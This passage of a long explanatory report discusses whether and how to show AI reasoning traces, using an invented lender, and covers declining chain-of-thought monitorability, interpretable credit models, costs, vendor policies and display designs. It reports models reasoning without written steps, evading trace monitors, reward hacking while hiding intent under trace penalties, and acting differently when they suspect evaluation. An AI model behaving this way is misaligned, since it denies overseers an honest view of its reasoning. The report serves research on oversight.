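These scores are not directly comparable with the March results, because models have less control over longer traces and the table covers a narrow range of lengths. But the range was the same for all three models, so length does not explain the rise. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that its chain of thought was being monitored.

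Models' ability to reason without writing out steps also improved sharply. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is eight minutes to an hour, because Astra scored too close to the maximum on the available tasks to be measured precisely. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

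The speed of the change is clearer when set against the earlier trend. If the horizon doubles once a year, the time it takes to grow from one value to another is

years = log₂(new horizon / old horizon).

At the old rate, the horizon would take about 2.3 years to grow from three minutes to 15, and about 3.7 years to grow from three minutes to 40. Astra was released within months of the data behind the three-minute estimate. The estimates are rough, but even growth to eight minutes would take about 1.4 years.

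AISI, which tests models from several developers before release, independently reached a similar conclusion. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of their findings on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

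AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their traces. *The First Few Tokens Matter* sometimes found this kind of control alongside lower monitorability. According to 凤凰网, recent models followed AISI's instructions better than earlier ones but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. These instructions were explicit, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. The decline extends beyond OpenAI, as Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the previous version.

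For the invented lender, the results on unwritten reasoning are probably the more troubling. An officer could assess a simple application, and perhaps even the self-employed man's statements, in well under 40 minutes. AISI tested mathematics, not loan files, so the limit for lending may differ. But the lender can no longer assume that a decision is hard enough to force its model to write down the important steps.

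A model may become harder to monitor while its behaviour improves. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes the two trends as being in tension. Results like this are also harder to interpret when a model is harder to monitor, because a monitor with access to less of the model's reasoning may raise fewer flags even if the model behaves no better.

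Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper, who worked at OpenAI when Astra was released, wrote that the trend deeply worried him and that there was no good substitute for monitoring the chain of thought. The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not reverse the trend. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests.

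### Where the changes come from

In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined four influences on the two proxies. It linked pretraining and some architecture changes to better unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning and model-generated data to higher controllability.

**Pretraining** is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure its success by perplexity, or how much the text surprises the model. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

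perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ... + ln pₙ)).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing out their steps. One plausible reason is that ordinary text often gives results without the working, so to predict the total at the bottom of a bill, a model has to add up the items internally. Developers are unlikely to give up better pretraining to keep reasoning traces informative, because better pretraining also makes models more capable.

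**Architecture** is the design of the network. *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026), a newspaper opinion column, describes a design that loops an interim result back through the transformer several times before producing a token, and suggests that Astra uses such a design. An 80-layer network that looped four times could do 320 layers' worth of work before writing anything. Korbak's argument would still hold in principle, but only for much longer calculations.

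Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI's November study found that it can make traces more controllable, but the March study found that rewarding models for verifiably correct answers cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on what the model is rewarded for. Training that rewards only solving equations does little to teach a model control over its wording, while training that rewards following detailed instructions might teach a skill that carries over to its trace.

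**Model-generated data** is text from earlier models that developers use to train new ones. If it includes traces that follow instructions about wording, a new model might learn to write its own traces the same way.

OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. However, Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding monitoring. Astra's score of 60.9 per cent therefore estimates only how often it can alter its trace when asked, not how often it hides its reasoning.

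### Training models to write informative traces

The decline may not be inevitable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If R is the trace and A is the output, then

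I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace and H(A | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose approval and refusal are equally likely at the invented lender, which gives an uncertainty of one bit. If reading a trace typically lets an officer predict the recommendation with 90 per cent confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the trace provides about 0.53 bits.

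Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. Training had compressed one model's traces, taught another to hide things from a monitor, and exposed the third to synthetic documents that affected its reasoning. In models with undamaged traces, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict. It also requires no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one.

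But a trace can be informative about an answer without explaining it. In a decision with only two outcomes, a trace containing only the word "refuse" would provide the full bit of information about the answer but give the officer no reasons for it. Longer outputs leave less room for this shortcut. Researchers would still need to test whether the method works on the largest commercial models, and whether it makes traces more likely to mention influences such as the manager's note.

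For now, a deployer may have some choice over how much its model writes. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power for the same result.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But 凤凰网 reports that AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

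### After a model upgrade

A faithfulness result applies to the version of the model that produced it. OpenAI's controllability scores rose from 1.7 to 60.9 per cent across three models, so a lender that tested the first would have had little idea what to expect from the third. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes a similar problem inside AI companies. A new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, but the monitoring system still compares it with the old model's behaviour until someone updates the rules. The invented lender's officers could likewise misjudge the new model's traces on self-employed income if they had learnt to trust the old model's.

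The lender should therefore test a new model before switching, using the same applications, the same planted notes and the same rule for counting mentions. It also needs enough cases to detect a change. With the old model, 21 of 60 traces mentioned the manager's note, or 35 per cent. Suppose the new model also changes 60 recommendations but mentions the note in only 12 of them, or 20 per cent. The standard error of the difference is

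√(0.35 × 0.65 / 60 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 60) ≈ 0.08,

so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a rise of about one percentage point to a fall of about 31. The traces may have become much less informative, or they may not have changed at all. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of this size, the lender would need about 135 changed recommendations from each model. If the note changes 30 per cent of recommendations, that means testing about 450 applications on each.

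The test files should also look like real ones, because a model that recognises a test may write a different trace from the one it would write for a customer. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real coding sessions OpenAI examined. The lender would do better to add a believable note to past applications than to invent applicants with implausible finances.

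If the supplier allows it, the lender can also run the same applications with written reasoning switched off. If the new model makes nearly the same recommendations either way, it probably doesn't need the written reasoning for those decisions, and the lender has less reason to expect the important steps to appear there. If the recommendations get much worse, the model probably does need the written reasoning, although it may still omit some of what influenced the decision.

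The supplier may have useful results. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice turns the paper's request for evaluation and reporting into a filing to the European AI Office. The lender can ask for the results for the exact version it plans to use. A general score would not show how often that version omits an applicant's address history from its reasoning, so the lender would still have to measure that itself.

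## What showing the working costs

Showing an AI system's working can have several separate drawbacks, which people often treat as a single trade-off between transparency and performance. A lender might lose accuracy by choosing a simpler kind of model, or a developer might lose some by training a model to write more clearly. Showing a trace also takes up readers' time and can reveal information that someone wanted to keep private.

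### Choosing a simpler model

The claim that transparency reduces accuracy is older than reasoning models. Lenders have long used statistical models to estimate each applicant's chance of default from a table of facts. Some are interpretable, which means a person can follow the whole calculation. A scorecard, for example, adds or subtracts points for each fact. Other models combine hundreds of small decision trees or use a neural network, and nobody can follow the calculation from start to finish. Many people assume that these "black boxes" predict better.

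Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth, particularly for tables of meaningful facts. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when such data is properly prepared. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors, yet three rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

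Complicated models can also lose accuracy in daily use, because staff make mistakes when they enter the data. Rudin supposes that each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. With 130 entries, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%.

Interpretable models can help analysts find faults in their data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team improved its predictions much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

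Research on credit data partly supports her. In 2018 FICO, which produces the main American credit score, ran a competition using real applications for home-equity credit. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a model for this data that has two rules, each with three conditions, and came within about two percentage points of the best model of any kind. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) concludes that the FICO data does not seem to require a black box, but leaves open whether other financial data does. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports building a fully interpretable lending model without losing accuracy.

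Other datasets show a larger gap. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanugire, 2026) compares models by AUC, which for loans is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The paper also cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, in which combinations of many models gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC.

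| Data | Simpler model | More complex model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit (accuracy) | Two rules: 72% | Best of any kind: about 74% | About 2 points |
| Taiwanese credit defaults (AUC) | Logistic regression: 0.719 | Boosted trees: 0.775 | 0.056 |
| Bank account ownership in East Africa (AUC) | Logistic regression: 0.854 | Boosted trees: 0.873 | 0.019 |

Logistic regression is the standard method behind scorecards, but it is not the most accurate interpretable model available. Generalised additive models fit a separate curve for each input and add up the results, so a lender could see exactly how the score changes as income rises. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven of these models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and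 interpretability. The survey *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes similar results outside finance, including a limited loss of accuracy across 16 tasks in drug research.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, finds no evidence of a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but says that making a model extremely small almost always reduces accuracy somewhat. A two-rule model may therefore be less accurate than a scorecard with 15 entries, even though people can follow both.

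Building a good interpretable model also takes work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would perform best, so a lender would have to try several. Rudin accepts that this work requires expertise many organisations lack, but argues that in high-stakes decisions analysts' time costs less than a flawed model.

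Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Tabular foundation models performed best on average. These models learn from huge numbers of mostly artificial tables and can then make predictions from a lender's past loans without further training. Their advantage was largest where data was scarce or defaults were rare.

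*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last stage of a tabular foundation model so that it shows how much weight each past case received. On 55 datasets, the three interpretable versions were 82.8 to 82.9 per cent accurate, within 0.12 points of a comparable opaque version. The strongest opaque version reached 83.3 per cent. However, a refused applicant would learn little from a list of weighted past borrowers about what she could change.

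Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise, in which a scorecard makes an estimate and boosted trees correct it. They measure how much of each prediction comes from the scorecard:

ρ = p / (p + |c|),

where p is the scorecard's estimate and c is the correction. If the scorecard puts the risk of default at 30 per cent and the trees add ten points, ρ is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The hybrid matched the accuracy of boosted trees on the Taiwanese data, but only 6.3 per cent of its predictions reached 0.9, the threshold for "fully interpretable". Most of the extra accuracy therefore came with some loss of clarity.

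The loss was uneven across groups. In the East African data, rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to receive a prediction with a ratio below 0.7, and people with at most primary education were 32 points more likely than those with more. Part of this may be arithmetic, because the same correction lowers the ratio more when the scorecard's estimate is small. The model was predicting who had a bank account, so groups with few accounts would tend to get small estimates and therefore low ratios. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio depends on the size of the estimate.

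All of this concerns which model to use, not whether to display its reasoning. The invented lender would risk losing accuracy only if it replaced its reasoning model with a scorecard, and research on tabular data cannot settle how well a scorecard would compare with a model that also reads bank statements and letters. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The lender could measure this by testing a scorecard and its reasoning model on the same past loans. If the scorecard were two percentage points less accurate, it would make 20 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applications, which the lender could weigh against the benefit of a calculation that anyone can check.

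### Training a model to be checked

Developers can also train a language model to write reasoning that people find easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests how this training affects accuracy. The paper calls reasoning legible when readers accept correct solutions and cannot be fooled by wrong ones that look similar.

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human checkers had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell right from wrong in solutions the model wrote before this training, but were slower and less accurate with those it wrote afterwards.

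Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models together. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learnt to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers.
2. The prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so.

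The sneaky solutions then became training material for the next verifier, so it gradually became harder to fool. In the version that worked best, the reward depended on V, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem. When V was above zero, the prover received

+V if the solution suited its role, or −V if it did not.

When the verifier scored a solution at or below average, the prover received −1 whether or not the answer was correct. If a helpful solution scores 0.4 above average, the prover earns 0.4 if the answer is correct and loses 0.4 if it is wrong. Because even a correct solution loses a full point when its score is not above average, the prover has a strong reason to write clearly.

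By the end of training, human checkers could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The experiment is good evidence that this drawback can arise, but it gives little indication of how large it would be elsewhere. It used one set of fairly easy problems with known answers, and the result depended on the size of the verifier. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

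Kirchner and colleagues suspect that they overstated the loss of accuracy, because their prover had to use the same written reasoning both to find the answer and to convince a reader. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. That might avoid the loss, but the reader would no longer see the reasoning that produced the answer. This may not matter for a mathematics problem, because a valid proof establishes the answer however the model found it. It would matter for the invented refusal, because a flawless argument about the 40 per cent limit could hide the role of the three addresses.

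The lender would also struggle to run this training on its own decisions, because the method requires correct answers and the lender has none for the people it refused. If the lender rewarded only persuasive reasoning, its model might become more persuasive but no easier to check. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, they found no significant change in how well people judged its solutions, although they warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

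### Penalising what a trace contains

Training can also damage a trace's value as evidence. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers used one model to check another's traces on programming tasks for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The monitor was very good at spotting it. But they also found that penalising a model whenever its trace reveals such a plan can teach it to keep cheating while hiding its intention.

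The penalty applies to what the model writes, so the model can avoid it either by behaving better or by leaving the bad behaviour out of the trace. Suppose the invented lender, embarrassed by traces that mention applicants' addresses, fine-tunes an open-weight model to stop mentioning them. The traces may soon look faultless while addresses still affect the model's recommendations, and the officers would have lost their only sign of the problem.

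OpenAI tries not to grade traces during training for this reason, but in 2026 it reported that it had accidentally done so with some models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure on traces would make them less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is cautiously favourable. It gives one expert's subjective estimate that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

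Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's traces to the system that calculated its rewards. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. The exposure may have done no harm, since its effect depends on whether the rewards favoured some traces over others. Customers cannot detect this kind of accident by reading traces, so they have to rely on developers to find and report it.

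This risk is a reason not to show raw traces to the public. A company whose customers read its model's traces has a reason to make them polite, brief and free of embarrassing remarks, and training for those qualities can change what the traces reveal. A company that keeps the raw trace for investigators can leave it untouched and polish a separate summary for customers. The evidence for this argument is incomplete, because OpenAI's experiment directly penalised the model for revealing misbehaviour, and training for politeness might do much less damage.

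### Money and readers' time

Suppliers usually charge for a model's output by the token, including the tokens in its trace. Suppose the invented lender's model writes a 3,000-token trace for each application, at a price of $20 per million tokens. Each trace costs

3,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.06,

so 100,000 decisions cost $6,000.

Anthropic charges the lender for all the tokens a model uses in its reasoning, even if it returns only a summary or no reasoning at all. Hiding the reasoning can make the visible answer start sooner, but it does not reduce the bill. To save money, the lender would have to make the model reason less. Anthropic lets customers do this with an "effort" setting. Some of its models also let them turn reasoning off, though others, including Claude Opus 5.5, do not. Unlike hiding the trace, reducing the reasoning may make answers on difficult applications less accurate.

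Most of the added cost of showing the reasoning is staff time. If officers spend one minute on the reasoning for each of 100,000 applications, they spend about 1,667 hours in total. At an assumed $30 an hour, that time costs $50,000, more than eight times the cost of generating the traces.

One minute is also too short to read a full trace. A 3,000-token trace in English is about 2,250 words by a common rule of thumb, and a typical adult would need roughly nine minutes to read it. Reading all 100,000 traces would take about 15,000 hours and cost $450,000. In practice, officers would skim them or read summaries. The lender could also show reasoning for only some applications. Spending a minute on each of the 10,000 hardest cases would cost about $5,000.

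The value of reading the reasoning depends on how many decisions it improves. At one minute each, reading it for 100 applications costs $50. If that prevents one more mistake than it causes, the lender pays $50 per mistake avoided, far less than the loss on a bad loan. But in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who read full traces solved fewer problems than those who saw only the answer. If loan officers responded the same way, the lender would spend the money and get worse decisions.

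### Copying, gaming and private information

A reasoning trace can help a competitor copy a model. The competitor sends the model many questions, collects the traces and answers, and trains its own model to produce similar text, a method researchers call distillation. Traces are especially useful for this because they supply worked examples as well as final answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated the method with its own models in January 2025, when it released the reasoning model R1 and several smaller models trained on R1's output.

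Copying mainly harms the company that developed the model. The invented lender buys its model from a supplier, so it loses little if a rival AI company copies the model, but the supplier may still give it less information to prevent copying. Rudin describes a similar conflict over COMPAS, whose makers would have to reveal a trade secret to let defendants see how it works. In her view, companies can profit from keeping a model secret while other people suffer from its errors.

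Organisations also worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. Rudin replies that a well-designed system should reward the behaviour it is meant to encourage. If the invented lender publishes its 40 per cent limit, some applicants will pay off debts before they apply, which makes them safer borrowers. Her argument is weaker for fraud checks. If a trace shows that the model compares the fonts on a bank statement, a forger learns which detail to fix and the lender gains nothing.

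Traces can also expose private information. The invented model reads everything in an application file and may write down facts about people other than the applicant. Suppose the applicant once had a joint account with a former partner, and the trace mentions that he missed payments on his own loan. Showing her the trace would reveal those missed payments to her. The trace might also reveal the lender's confidential instructions to the model or the name of an employee who had raised a concern.

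The wording of a raw trace can also cause trouble, because nobody edits it for tone. An applicant might read a line describing her as "unstable", even if the model rejected that description two lines later. Such remarks may help an investigator who wants to know what the model considered, but the applicant may take them as the lender's opinion of her. Automatic filters can remove some of this material, but readers then cannot tell whether the missing lines were harmless or important.

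These examples show what could go wrong, but not how often. A lender could estimate the risk by checking a few hundred of its own traces for other people's details, security information and offensive language before deciding who may see them.

### What vendors show

Vendors have mostly moved towards showing less. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw traces and showed users a summary. It wanted to monitor the traces without training them to please users, and it also cited competitive advantage. The first reason deserves more weight because the later experiment on penalties supports it, whereas hiding traces for competitive advantage protects OpenAI without helping its users.

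DeepSeek took the opposite approach with R1. It showed the full traces and published the model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers could run the model and read everything it wrote.

Anthropic also showed full traces at first, and *Extended thinking*, its documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, presented the visible reasoning as a form of transparency. According to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, with some passages redacted, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries and an encrypted copy of the full text. Initially, Anthropic needed to condense only about 5 per cent of Claude 4's traces, because most were short enough to show in full.

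Anthropic's current rules are stricter. According to its guide, newer models do not return even a summary unless the customer asks for one. Several may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. The guide says summaries prevent misuse but does not describe the misuse. A test feature can return short progress updates between a model's actions while the rest of the reasoning stays hidden.

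Google also replaced the raw traces of its Gemini models with summaries in 2025. Developers objected that they had used the full text to debug their applications, and that a summary could leave out the step where the model went wrong. The invented lender would have the same problem if its model began to misread self-employed applicants' bank statements. The summary might include only "estimated average income", when the lender needed to see which payments the model had counted twice.

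An organisation that needs raw traces can still run an open-weight model such as R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. It would have to compare that model's accuracy with the best hosted model's, pay for computers or a hosting company, and take responsibility for protecting the private information in the traces.

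## Choosing what staff see and checking that it works

An organisation that can get its model's raw traces still has to decide what to show staff while they work. The invented lender has to choose when a loan officer sees the model's output, how much reasoning to show with it, and what kind of information to include. The lender also needs to check whether the display improves decisions, because officers may like it or accept more recommendations without making better decisions.

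### Before or after officers decide

Showing the recommendation as soon as an officer opens a file saves time, and it may help new officers who are worse than the model at picking out the details that matter. But it could also anchor officers on the recommendation, so that they follow the model about as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

The lender could instead require officers to record their own decision first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied ways to make people think before they accept an AI's advice, known as cognitive forcing. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, summarise this work as showing that forcing may reduce over-reliance but require more effort. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, add that making people engage with explanations can leave them less satisfied.

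Recording a first decision also lets the lender see how the model's advice changed officers' decisions. Suppose officers initially disagree with the model on 200 files, and the model is right on 100 of them. If officers switch to the model's answer on 60 of the files where it is right and 55 where it is wrong, they are deferring to it about equally often in both cases. If they switch on 60 where it is right but only 15 where it is wrong, they are distinguishing good advice from bad.

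This method fails when officers treat the first decision as a formality. Decisions entered within seconds of opening a file would be a sign of this. It is also only a partial remedy, since Chen's participants all decided first and seeing reasoning still increased their agreement. It is expensive too, as first decisions on 100,000 applications would cost $100,000 at two minutes each and $30 an hour. Requiring them on a random tenth of applications would cost $10,000 and still show how officers respond to advice.

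### How much reasoning to show

A bare answer is the quickest to read, and in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw only answers did at least as well as the others. But a bare answer gives an officer nothing to check, so he has to assess the application himself or take the answer on trust. If he overrules the model, he may do so as often when it is right as when it is wrong.

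A summary gives a loan officer a short list of reasons to check, but the officer may not notice what it omits. The lender could test this with past applications in which one detail should have changed the decision, such as a debt that would be paid off in two months. If officers catch the detail less often with the summary than without it, the summary is drawing their attention away from the file.

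The lender could also put the full trace behind a button for officers to open when they need it, but they may never do so. In *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), nine of the 16 participants, all of whom used AI chatbots more than once a week, said they rarely reviewed a model's reasoning, and two said they never did. Counting how often officers open the trace would not show whether it helps, because some may open it only to find a sentence that justifies a decision they have already made. Comparing files with and without an opened trace would also mislead, since officers probably open it for the hardest cases.

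The effort of checking may matter more than the amount of text. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggest that an explanation is more likely to reduce over-reliance when checking it is easier than doing the task. If an officer needs ten minutes to assess an application and nine to read the trace, the trace saves only one minute. A display that puts the 42 per cent next to the relevant lines of the bank statements might cut the check to one minute. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 of 100 applications, checking all 100 catches half of the errors, and staff time costs $30 an hour. Nine-minute checks would then cost $45 for each error caught, and one-minute checks would cost $5.

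### Sources, uncertainty and counter-arguments

The kind of information matters as well as the amount:

| What officers see | What speaks for it | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | They can compare a claim with the document behind it | They accept claims that the linked document does not support |
| Uncertainty | They can spend more time on doubtful files | Flagged recommendations are wrong no more often than others |
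| Arguments for and against | They see reasons to doubt the recommendation | They reject right and wrong recommendations equally often |
| Actions taken | They can check what the system did | They miss wrong or skipped steps |

The evidence is most encouraging for showing sources. Kim and colleagues, cited by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong ones, but that sources people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

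However, an answer can sound well sourced without giving readers anything to verify. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 exchanges between people and AI chatbots from two collections of real conversations. When a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9 per cent of the AI's answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. The software that detected appeals to authority made mistakes, but after a rough correction for false detections, appeals were still about 16 times as common as web addresses. The lender should therefore require a link to a specific document and not count phrases such as "according to bank records" as sources.

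The evidence is mixed on whether showing staff the AI's uncertainty helps them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite two laboratory studies in which expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance or highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors. They also cite research in which marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down, and did not reliably help them rely on the AI appropriately. Whether warnings help depends largely on how accurate they are. A flag helps officers decide what to check if 30 of every 100 flagged recommendations are wrong, compared with 10 of every 100 others, but it wastes their time if the figures are 12 and 11.

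In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of the relevant exchanges. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was about 10 per cent higher, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was about 4 per cent higher. These differences are small, and the questions may be harder when the model is uncertain. Visible reasoning traces were not consistently associated with either response. In one collection they were associated more with disputes than with requests for support, and in the other the reverse was true. The records also omit checking that users did outside the conversation, so they cannot show which display leads to better decisions.

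Showing arguments for and against a recommendation gave the lowest rate of false trust in the small experiment by Palod and colleagues. But a model can write a counter-argument for anything, and officers may stop reading the objections if they learn that every recommendation comes with two. The arguments also reveal little about why the model made its recommendation, so they suit an officer deciding a case better than an auditor investigating one.

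### Linking each claim to its evidence

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail to help researchers check an AI's answers about scientific papers. The software divides each answer into separate claims and matches them to claims and evidence in the papers. It also lists relevant claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer. That list might be the most useful part for the invented lender, whose summary omitted the expiring debt.

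In the experiment, 26 scientists and research engineers from NASA edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on missions to Mars. They used PaperTrail for one text and a simpler display for the other, in which clicking on a sentence brought up the source passage. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how little of the AI's text people changed:

reliance = 1 − d / n,

where d is the number of words added, deleted or replaced and n is the length of the longer version, ignoring common words such as "the". Someone who replaced 60 of 300 words would score 0.8.

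| | Simpler display | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

PaperTrail made people more wary of the AI but did little to change how much of its text they kept. Time pressure is one likely reason. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a question. More than half mentioned time constraints, and one reported relying on the AI more because of them. A loan officer with a long queue of applications might also doubt the model but accept its recommendation anyway.

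The reliance score counts changes whether or not they corrected anything. A person who checked every claim and found them all sound would get the same score as one who checked nothing. The study therefore doesn't show whether PaperTrail improved the final texts.

The PaperTrail results do give a reason to distrust staff surveys. With the simpler display, people who trusted the AI more also changed less of its text (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was 0.06. If the lender introduced a similar tool, asking officers how much they trusted the model might reveal almost nothing about how they used it.

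### Letting staff edit the reasoning

An editable display would let officers add facts the model lacks, such as an applicant's new job, to the reasoning before it gives its recommendation. Pang and colleagues tested the idea with Hippo, a prototype that arranges a reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1 as a tree of topics. Users can add, change or delete parts of the tree, and Hippo pauses to ask them questions when the model has made an assumption about them. It then generates a new answer from the edited reasoning.

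The 16 participants used Hippo for one personal dilemma and an ordinary trace for another. They could edit the reasoning in both, so the study compared two ways of presenting it. On seven-point scales, participants rated their sense of control at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the ordinary trace, and their awareness of the model's assumptions at 6.25 and 4.69. One participant knew that the ordinary trace was editable but did not know where to start.

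Feeling in control did not make people reliably more careful. Their caution in reading the final answer rose from 3.56 to 4.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven people became more cautious and seven became less cautious. One of those who became less cautious trusted the answer to match their feedback. That could be a problem at the lender, because an officer who edits the reasoning until it supports his view no longer has an independent opinion to compare with his own. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study could not measure whether people decided better.

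Editing also requires a trace that the lender can change and a model that uses the edited version. If the recommendation stays the same after an officer adds the new job, he may wrongly conclude that the model considered the job and found it unimportant. The lender could test whether the model uses edits by adding facts that should change the recommendation and counting how often it changes.

### Staff who supervise agents

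An AI agent carries out a series of actions instead of making a single recommendation. Staff who supervise an agent need to see its actions as well as the reasons it gives, because it can write that it will check something and then not check it.

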